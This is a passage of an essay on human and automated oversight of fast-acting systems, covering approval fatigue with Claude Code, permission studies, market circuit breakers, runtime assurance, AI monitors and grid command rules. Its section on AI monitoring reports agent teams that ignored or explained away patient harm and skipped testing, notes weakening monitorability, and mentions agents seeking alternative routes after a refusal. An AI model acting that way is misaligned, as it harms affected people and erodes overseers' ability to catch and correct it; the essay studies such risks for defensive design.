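The 90% in this example is generous. Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s and distinguish two errors. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and an error of commission when they follow the machine's bad advice despite contrary evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in 1999 with students on a simulated flight task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of the events they had to watch for, while those with a usually reliable aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to announce.

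People also find it hard to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Their task was much like that of a person on the loop.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. When the person was more accurate than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, and in most of them the AI gave advice on separate cases. Researchers have since turned to studying people who supervise AI agents,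 which may ask permission for each action.

Anthropic, an AI developer with an interest in the result, ran the largest such test. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work with Claude Code, its agent for writing software, in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

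Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI check on each command, blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

Anthropic used these results to justify letting the classifier replace human approval by default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A grid engineer, by contrast, has years of training and knows what a mistake would do. Still, the dangerous command was obvious to anyone who read it properly, and most errors in a control room are subtler. If the reviewer in the worked example caught 13.6% of wrong actions, about 86 of the 100 wrong ones would go through.

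The figures also cast doubt on the idea that people and machines catch each other's mistakes. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or about 5%. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot. If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

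Ordinary users behave much like the testers. Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But by June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let almost any command run without a request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this kind of behaviour to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

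New users let an AI agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to Anthropic usage data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the same data and notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop), which may be a sensible use of their attention. The usage data can't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

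Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code can miss harm from these actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. An infrastructure overseer who inspects only the final state of a system could miss harm in the same way.

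In a survey, developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also face more requests, so this doesn't show that knowing about risks makes people careless. The survey relied on self-reported habits and its sample was not representative, but it gives little reason to hope that warnings alone will make reviewers attentive.

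### A better result, and why it may not last

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 11 actions that were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

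The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised ones and about 6% of the necessary ones. Their catch rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. They had few requests to review, and each described its consequences in plain language. Unauthorised actions were also common, at 7 in 18, which regularly reminded participants to look for them. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

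In the experiment, about 87% of the participants' stops were justified, but that share would fall sharply if errors were rarer. If only 1 action in 10,000 were wrong, and participants stayed just as alert, with the same catch rate and the same rate of mistaken stops, about 1 stop in 1,000 would be justified. Good results in a trial with many planted errors can therefore be a poor guide to how useful a reviewer's stops will be in real operation.

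Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. A second group of 35 set one rule (allow, forbid or ask each time) for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. The assistant then sent them about 11 requests instead of 18, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the unauthorised activity than the group asked to approve each action.

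The participants who wrote rules mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan's experiment cannot confirm this. Some participants joined in a later round of recruitment that placed everyone in the rule-writing group, so the assignment was not fully random. Participants felt firmly in control under every arrangement, which is a good reason not to judge oversight by how in control overseers say they feel.

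A third group of 44 participants had an AI model screen the actions first. The model referred all seven unauthorised actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. Better detection isn't enough if the person who receives the warning has no clear standard for refusing.

### Conditions under which a human check helps

The measure of success depends on the reviewer's purpose. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and achieving a better result together than the person or the machine could alone. To take over, the person must already know the state of the system. To catch errors, the person must be able to detect them and have an intervention that works. Achieving a better joint result is the most demanding, because the person must also leave the machine alone when it is right.

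Half an hour before the blackout, the Iberian control rooms met the conditions for catching a problem. The power swings that began at 12:03 lasted nearly five minutes, control-room software could detect them, and Spanish and French staff had a common protocol for dealing with them. The measures worked, and they worked again when a different swing appeared at 12:19, but they also raised the voltage, which helped create the conditions for the collapse. Even a timely and correct intervention may use up safety margin somewhere else, and staff need to see that as it happens. The panel recommended that operators have a live view of their reactive-power reserves, which would give them this information.

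People also seem to examine plans more critically than single steps. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the difference doesn't measure how many errors they catch. But a plan includes the purpose of the work, which a person can compare with what they wanted. To judge a single command, they often have to guess what it is for. By the same reasoning, a grid engineer can probably judge a proposed schedule for the afternoon better than one of the hundreds of adjustments within it.

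Saving people's attention for actions with serious consequences also helps. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. How closely practitioners looked at a request depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, how rushed they were and what the action could do. They set their firmest limits on sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task. Reviewers can better decide where to spend their time when they can easily see from a request what the action will affect and whether anyone can undo it.

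Drawing on the same interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only show that someone is tired. This is a danger for any system that gains more freedom by collecting approvals. An AI that runs a water network might be allowed to open valves without asking because engineers approved its last 500 requests. Those approvals may show that its decisions were good, or only that the engineers were bored. Planting a few harmless test errors among the requests would help to distinguish the two. Reviewers would also see errors more often, which might keep them more alert, although the planted errors should not count towards the system's error rate.

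Salerno and colleagues also want permission systems to distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. If a reviewer refuses only a particular command, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing, and the reviewer then has to catch each new attempt.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its classifier did far better than the testers. The advice is reasonable when such changes are rare and the reviewer knows the system well. It would be much less useful for an AI that made high-stakes changes all day, because its reviewers would soon be like the testers who had already answered 50 requests.

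Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the answers, developers asked for agents whose actions are bounded, visible or reversible. Of these properties, reversibility helps a slow reviewer most because it allows more time before harm occurs.

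## What can people control when they cannot review each action?

People can set limits on what a system may do and decide what happens when it reaches one. A machine then enforces the limits as fast as the system acts. Because people set the limits in advance, they can spend months choosing one and consult as many experts as needed.

Financial markets have the longest experience with automation that acts far too quickly for people to approve each action. Computers place a large share of the orders on American exchanges, and two well-documented failures, both involving conventional automation, show what limits can and cannot do.

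### The Flash Crash

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an American mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Share prices had been falling because of the Greek debt crisis, and the company wanted to protect its holdings. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010) reprints the summary of a joint report on that afternoon by staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

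The company could choose how much human judgement to use. For an earlier sale, it had combined manual orders with algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time it used an algorithm set only to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes.

A cap on the seller's share of trading volume is a weak safeguard against swamping the market when volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy, as it was here. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly and hold little for long, bought many of the first contracts and began selling them at 2:41. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. All these trades counted as volume, and the algorithm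 sold faster as volume rose. Andrei Kirilenko of the CFTC and colleagues, who studied more than 15,000 trading accounts, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

By 2:45:28 the E-Mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

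CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the five-second pause with giving traders time to supply the missing orders. CME was praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its account. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening, so the pause must have helped mainly by breaking the feedback between machines. The pause did not stop the algorithm that had started the trouble, which had sold about 35,000 contracts before it and sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards, while prices were rising.

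The pause covered only one contract, and a separate crisis soon followed in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check the situation. Staff now had to decide whether the prices were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Others traded manually, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of their usual securities.

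Each pause made sense for the firm that paused, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Some sell orders met only "stub quotes", unrealistic placeholder prices that firms post to meet a duty to always offer a price, and shares traded for a penny or for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, agreed to cancel all of these trades. A power-grid operator cannot undo a blackout afterward, so limits for a grid have to be right more often than limits for a market.

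### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), it lost more than $460 million on 1 August because a technician had not copied new code to one of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

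That old function split a customer's order into small ones and used a counter to determine when the customer had received enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on the old function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, it sent small orders to the market without stopping.

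Knight received 212 customer orders of this kind and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. After about 45 minutes it had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own.

People had been watching throughout. From 8:01 a.m. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the fault, but nobody had set them up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings, didn't show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

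The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. If the unwanted position grew steadily, it grew by about $2.5 million a second. A working limit would have stopped the orders in about one second, before anyone could have reviewed them.

Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it traded instead of disconnecting it from the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function there too. Knight had no written procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff may well have hesitated because disconnecting would have cut off customers with legitimate orders, which is a good reason to make that decision before a failure occurs.

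The law already required Knight to have the missing limit. Since July 2011, SEC Rule 15c3-5 had required brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed a preset amount of capital. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order-sending system malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply. In its first penalty under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the error had cost.

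### Who can stop a trade

American and European regulators now require several layers of control, and they differ in who can set them off.

| Control | What sets it off | Who or what acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price bands (US) | A share's price reaches a band around its recent average, usually 5% either way for large companies | Exchanges' computers, then the share's main exchange | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
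| Market-wide halt (US) | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close | All exchanges, automatically | 15 minutes' halt at 7% or 13%, unless it is after 3:25 p.m.; closure for the day at 20% |
| Pre-trade limits (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | An order looks wrong, duplicates another or exceeds a capital limit | The broker's own systems | The order never reaches the exchange |
| Repeat limit (EU) | A trading strategy has run a preset number of times | The trading firm's system | The strategy stops until a designated employee restarts it |
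| Kill function (EU) | Staff judge that there is an emergency | Authorised staff at the trading firm | Cancels any or all of the firm's unfilled orders |

The last two come from a European Union regulation, known as RTS 6, that has applied since January 2018. It also requires the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk-control team to monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does at any time. Exchanges have their own kill function under a companion regulation, so a firm that has lost control of its computers can ask the exchange to use it.

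Five seconds is a demanding standard for an alert, but at Knight's pace the unwanted position would have grown by about $12 million in that time, and by another $150 million for each minute that staff took to respond. A kill function cancels only unfilled orders, so Knight would still have held all the shares it had already bought. It therefore works best as a backup to a limit that blocks bad orders.

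In the table, only the kill function depends on a person deciding to stop. Nobody has to make the hard decision to close the New York Stock Exchange, and traders know in advance when it will close. The repeat limit is perhaps the best model for an AI that runs infrastructure, because the machine stops by itself and a named person must decide it is safe to restart.

Fixed thresholds have a mixed record. In 2010 the American market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, so the Flash Crash, a fall of about 9%, did not trigger it. Regulators later replaced that threshold with the present ones. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and the index did not fall as far as 13% on any of them. That is encouraging, although nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halt.

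China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt when the stock market fell 5% and a closure for the day when it fell 7%. On 7 January the market reached both thresholds and closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator abandoned the scheme that evening. The thresholds were so close together that investors who returned after the first halt had a strong incentive to sell before the second. Designers of such limits have to consider how people will act when they see one approaching.

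### A simple controller that takes over in time

Halting works in a market because most traders can wait 15 minutes. Water keeps flowing into a reservoir whether or not anyone is controlling it. For systems like this, engineers use runtime assurance, which has three parts:

- An advanced controller does the everyday work. It may be an AI that nobody can fully verify.
- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe.
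- A monitor switches from the advanced controller to the simple one while the simple one can still recover.

The monitor only has to check whether the simple controller could still bring the system back to a safe state. That is much easier than judging whether the advanced controller's decisions are good, and engineers can often work it out with arithmetic.

The computer scientist Lui Sha argued for this design in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one derived from the older 747. The sophisticated controller must keep the aircraft within conditions that the simpler one could handle. Some F-16 fighters carry a related system, with a human pilot in place of the sophisticated controller. It takes over at about the last moment when it calculates that an automatic pull-up would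 still clear the ground. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn.

Suppose a reservoir must stay below 100 metres. In the worst storm the water can rise 2 metres an hour, and the relief gate takes 3 hours to open. An AI normally decides how much water to release, and the simple controller does nothing except open the gate. The latest safe moment to switch is at

100 m − (2 m per hour × 3 hours) = 94 m.

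The monitor has to switch at 94 metres, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong and the AI may have an excellent plan for the next few hours. If the monitor waited until 96 metres and the plan failed, the water could reach 102 metres before the gate was fully open.

A real dam would need a lower threshold. If the monitor reads the level every 15 minutes, the water could rise half a metre between readings, and if the gauge can read 0.3 metres too low, the switch has to happen at 93.2 metres. Giving a duty engineer an hour to approve the switch would lower the threshold by another 2 metres, to 91.2. The river authority can see how much stored water it would give up for human approval, and may reasonably decide that people should set the threshold and let the monitor act on it without waiting for approval.

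The authority also has to decide when the AI gets control back. If that happened as soon as the water dropped below the threshold, control could pass back and forth repeatedly. The authority could prevent this by setting a lower water level for returning control, or by requiring an engineer to find out first why the water rose so far.

The calculation depends on its assumptions. If a storm raises the water by 3 metres an hour, a switch at 94 metres lets it reach 103. The open gate must also be able to release water at least as fast as it arrives, and the danger must be measurable as a number. This is easy for a water level and feasible for the voltage on a grid, but no gauge can show whether an AI agent's change to a cloud network is what its operator wanted.

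### Can AI monitor AI?

Where no gauge exists, developers increasingly use another AI model as the monitor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes this as typical practice in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The monitor reads the other model's actions and often the reasoning text that model produces while planning them. A suspicious result can block the action, trigger another automatic safeguard or send the case to a person.

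An AI monitor is fast and doesn't get bored, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than the human testers did. But such results may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports on AISI's pre-release tests of new models, which track the properties that let a monitor catch a model doing something undesirable. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

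UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. Engineers cannot prove that an AI monitor will work, as they can for a relief gate. An infrastructure operator should therefore assume that a monitor's detection rate applies only to the monitor and model tested, and test again whenever either changes.

Adding more AI agents doesn't necessarily produce more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of one project manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Catching 95% of the cases in the test would have cost at least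 $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Teams often made worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases on average than a single agent's programs. Two older models had gaps of about 35 points, and the two least capable had almost none. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work. They were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and when they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

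Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. Across the five models, the share of cases caught rose by about 26 percentage points, enough to match a single agent. About three-quarters of the gain came from testing more and from finding and fixing more problems.

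The safety lead alone gave uneven results on two of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written statement of what the program had to do to be safe. The statement alone did not increase testing, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious.

Srinivasan and colleagues found smaller gaps, of 3 to 17 points, when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, and the lack of checking explained those gaps less well. They tested only Claude models, and the agents were building software rather than supervising a running system. Still, Knight's staff behaved much like the unsupervised teams. Ninety-seven emails went to a group in which nobody was responsible for acting on them. An operator with several AI monitors should give one of them, or preferably a person, responsibility for the whole system and the power to stop it.

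### When the limit or the monitor is wrong

The main objection to relying on limits is that they reflect what people understood when they set them. The Spanish grid's automatic defences were designed to handle a shortage of generation, but the grid had a voltage surge. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider more broadly whether it could stop wrong orders from any system and for any reason. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

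An operator can partly avoid this by basing limits on what a system is for, rather than on a list of past failures. The servers at Knight existed to split customers' orders into smaller ones, so the number of shares going out should never have exceeded the number coming in. A control that compared the two would have caught the fault even if no one had imagined a forgotten function on an eighth server. Such limits go out of date more slowly but still need revision. For example, the worst storm a reservoir must handle may become more severe as the climate warms.

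A monitor may also share the faults of the system it watches. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 of every 100 wrong actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 wrong action in 100 gets past both. If 5 of each monitor's 10 misses come from a blind spot they share, slightly more than 5 get past both, and a third monitor with the same blind spot would catch almost none of those.

Systems developed separately can still make the same mistakes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Students at two universities had written the versions independently, yet the versions failed together far more often than chance would explain. AI models have a similar problem. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two language models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer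 60% of the time.

The usual reply is to make monitors as independent and varied as possible, which makes them less likely to fail together but doesn't rule it out. Having monitors measure different things probably matters more than having different people build them. Two AI models that read the same false water level will both be wrong, but a float switch at 94 metres, with its own power supply and no connection to the AI's data, would still open the gate. The monitor also has to keep working when the main system fails, unlike the repair software at AWS that went down with the system it served.

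Independence is harder to achieve when the monitor is itself an AI. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that developers now oversee their internal agents mainly with AI monitors, often built from their own models. They propose that outside evaluators work inside the company and test its claims, including whether the monitors cover every use of the agents and would detect one that had gone rogue. Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Apollo would presumably gain work if the idea spread, but there is still a fair argument for outside review, because Knight's compliance staff reviewed their own firm's controls and found them satisfactory.

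## Who may give orders in a power-grid control room?

In North America, only certified people may give orders in a grid control room, and written rules determine who must obey those orders and when they may refuse. The AI tools that grid operators have described so far give advice, and a person decides whether to act on it.

Preset limits and automatic defences can't cover every situation, so somebody has to decide what to do in the others. This is hard to arrange on a grid. The Eastern Interconnection, the largest grid in North America, stretches from central Canada to Florida. Its large generators all turn in step, so a fault in Ohio can affect New York within seconds. Hundreds of companies own and run parts of the grid, and they need to know in advance who has the authority to give orders.

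### Where people enter

Several layers of control run at once, each at its own speed. Nearly all the automation in them is conventional.

| Layer | Typical speed | What acts | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | About a tenth of a second | Relays, devices that detect a fault and disconnect the line or generator | Engineers choose the settings in advance |
| Frequency control | Seconds | Governors on the generators, then central software that corrects their output | Staff watch and can suspend the central software |
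| Dispatch | About five minutes | Software that works out the cheapest safe output for each power station | Staff watch, adjust and give extra orders |
| Planning | A day to several years | Engineers using simulations | People decide which plants will run and when a line may close for repair |

People are in command of the relays, on the loop for frequency control and dispatch, and in the loop for planning. Spoken orders are useful only in the two slower layers. The recipient must repeat the order, and the person who gave it must confirm that the repetition is correct. This takes perhaps half a minute, a worthwhile delay to avoid disconnecting the wrong line but far too long to stop a fault.

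### Who must obey whom

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the rules. They become binding in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In *Order No. 817* (2015), FERC approved the current rules on giving orders.

The reliability coordinator is at the top of the chain of command. It is an organisation whose staff watch a wide area that may include many companies' lines and power stations. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* standard (IRO-001) requires the coordinator to protect the reliability of its area, either by acting directly or by issuing operating instructions. An operating instruction is a command to change some part of the grid or keep it as it is, such as "raise your output by 200 megawatts" or "leave that line in service".

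A second standard, NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001), gives similar powers to two kinds of organisation below the coordinator.

| Who gives the order | Its job | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | Watches a wide area | Everyone below, including power stations and local distribution companies |
| Transmission operator | Runs high-voltage lines | Balancing authorities, power stations, distribution companies |
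| Balancing authority | Keeps supply equal to demand | Transmission operators, power stations, distribution companies |

Transmission operators and balancing authorities can command each other. A balancing authority might order a transmission operator to keep a line open to imports while the transmission operator orders the balancing authority to reduce those imports because the line is overheating. Both must obey the reliability coordinator, so it can settle the dispute. No call is needed when two organisations have calculated different limits for the same equipment, because the transmission operator must follow the stricter one.

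A company may refuse an order only if it physically cannot carry it out, or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. It must tell the coordinator that it can't comply and be able to show the requirement it relied on. A power station ordered to raise its output may refuse because its boiler is already at the manufacturer's limit, but not because the price is too low or its manager thinks the order is a mistake.

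NERC grades violations of its standards by severity, and it always grades an unjustified refusal of an order as "Severe". Companies must keep voice recordings of orders for 90 days and other records for a year, so investigators can establish who ordered what.

Because there are few valid reasons to refuse an order, the chain of command is fast and predictable, but a bad order will usually be carried out. NERC in effect accepts some bad orders in exchange for fewer arguments. That tradeoff seems right if the coordinator can see more of the grid than the people it commands, but it would look much worse if the coordinator's information were wrong.

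Orders are binding at all times. An earlier draft would have made only emergency "directives" mandatory, but FERC objected that a routine decision to switch a line on or off can matter just as much. The change also helps because nobody has to agree that there is an emergency before obeying.

The chain of command over the grid crosses a national border, but each government keeps the authority to enforce the shared rule on its own side. British Columbia adopted the text of IRO-001 and made it mandatory from October 2017. The province's own utilities commission enforces it.

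The people who give the orders must be certified. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003) requires a certified system operator at every position that controls the main grid in real time. A reliability coordinator's staff must show competence in eight areas, including voltage, protection equipment and emergencies. Uncertified staff may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it.

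### The blackout of 14 August 2003

NERC's operating rules were voluntary in 2003. They became mandatory after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint task force of the two governments published the standard account of the blackout in April 2004.

The trouble began in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. At 2:14 p.m. its conventional alarm software stopped working without alerting the staff. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees the company had not trimmed, and relays disconnected the lines. None was carrying more than its rated load, and the first was carrying less than half. The company's computer staff restarted the failed servers but did not tell the control room about the failure. When outsiders phoned about signs of trouble, the operators had no alarms to confirm the reports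 and were slow to believe them.

The reliability coordinator, then called the Midwest ISO, should have noticed, but its own analysis software had been producing unusable results since about 12:15 p.m. An analyst fixed the cause, forgot to switch the automatic runs back on, and went to lunch. The software wasn't fully working again until 4:04 p.m. Two minutes later another Ohio line disconnected under a heavy overload, and the failure spread across the north-east in about seven minutes.

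FirstEnergy's staff had time to act, with an hour and 52 minutes between the loss of their alarms and the start of the cascade, compared with 84 seconds for Spanish staff in 2025. The investigators concluded that cutting off customers using about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 p.m. could have prevented the wider blackout, but nobody gave that order because nobody knew it was needed.

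The task force's first recommendation was to make the reliability rules mandatory, with penalties. Congress did so in 2005, and the first standards became enforceable in 2007. FirstEnergy had broken several voluntary rules without penalty, which was a good argument for the change. But the blackout is weaker evidence that the coordinator should have the power to give orders. A legally binding order from the Midwest ISO would have made little difference that afternoon, because its staff could not see the problem either.

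Several duties in TOP-001 address this loss of visibility. A transmission operator must make sure someone assesses the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes. It must warn its coordinator and affected neighbours of every planned outage of its monitoring tools, and of any unplanned outage that lasts 30 minutes or more. Its control-room staff must have the authority to approve planned maintenance on those tools, so computer staff can't take them offline unannounced. It must test the backup for its data links every 90 days and start repairs within two hours if the test fails.

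Operators can't fulfil a duty to report a failure they don't know about, as happened at FirstEnergy. A later NERC standard, TOP-010, addresses this by requiring a separate monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software stops. Any AI that filters or summarises alarms would need something similar, because seeing no alarms can mean either that nothing is wrong or that the filter has failed.

The task force also asked that operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines be protected from legal liability and from retaliation by their employers. An operator who expects to be fired for blacking out Cleveland is unlikely to do it, even with the formal authority.

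### AI as an adviser

An AI tool is advisory if a person must act on its output before anything on the grid changes, and it has direct control if its output moves equipment by itself. By this test, almost all the AI tools that grid operators have described in their control rooms are advisory.

In North America, NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations treated the technology as support for human operators. The same month, PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., was cautious about its early AI experiments. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" and lists five things a company needs to use it successfully over the long term.

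AI models have improved greatly since then, but their role in control rooms appears to have changed less. The recommendations that ERCOT described in 2025 still went to human operators. In Germany, the research organisation Fraunhofer has developed GridCompanion, an assistant that simplifies analysis for control-room staff and, according to VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026), does so without interfering with the running of the grid. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage network, has an AI-based tool called GridOptions that suggests ways to reroute power around overloaded lines.

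China's grid companies are also investing heavily in AI. State Grid, which supplies more than a billion people, launched a large AI model called Guangming in December 2024 for uses including grid planning and operation. The AI platform on the Yalong River also covers dispatch, but it belongs to a power producer, which normally takes orders from a grid control room. Neither example shows an AI commanding a grid.

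The European project AI4REALNET is studying how far the role of AI could expand in electricity, railways and air traffic control. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a summary in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, describes three levels of automation. At the lowest, people keep full control and AI assists them. In the middle, people and AI decide together and learn from each other. At the highest, AI controls the system under human supervision.

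The project's electricity partners include TenneT and RTE, the French grid operator. Its software agents learn by trial and error in a simulator, then recommend actions to staff. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the public release will also include a module that estimates how uncertain a forecast is, and tools based on "hypervision", a style of display that groups many separate alarms into a few tasks for the operator.

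AI4REALNET has not yet established whether operators make better decisions with such an assistant. In February, AI4REALNET (2026) was still testing its code and planned to combine the components at RTE in April, so there has been little time to try the complete system with working staff. A useful trial would give experienced operators the same simulated emergencies with and without the assistant. The assistant should be wrong in some of these emergencies, because the experiments on automation bias suggest that people do worst when it is.

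On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator launched an audit of how gas, water and electricity companies use AI (Walton 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The regulator also began requiring twice-yearly reports on AI use.

A report every six months may be most useful for showing when a tool moves from advice to control, since it comes too late to stop staff from following a bad recommendation. The move can be gradual. A company might first let staff accept a recommendation with one click, then let the software act if nobody objects within a minute, and finally remove the one-minute wait. A regulator that asks only whether a company "uses AI" would get the same answer at every stage, so it should also ask how often staff reject the advice and what happens if they do nothing.

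### Customers outside the chain of command

Data centres also test the chain of command, because they can change their demand faster than anyone can give an order, and most of them don't yet have to obey one.

NERC responded to these sudden changes on 4 May 2026 with its highest level of alert (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026). The alert concerns "computational loads", which include data centres that train AI or mine cryptocurrency. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that some events removed more than 1,000 megawatts within seconds.

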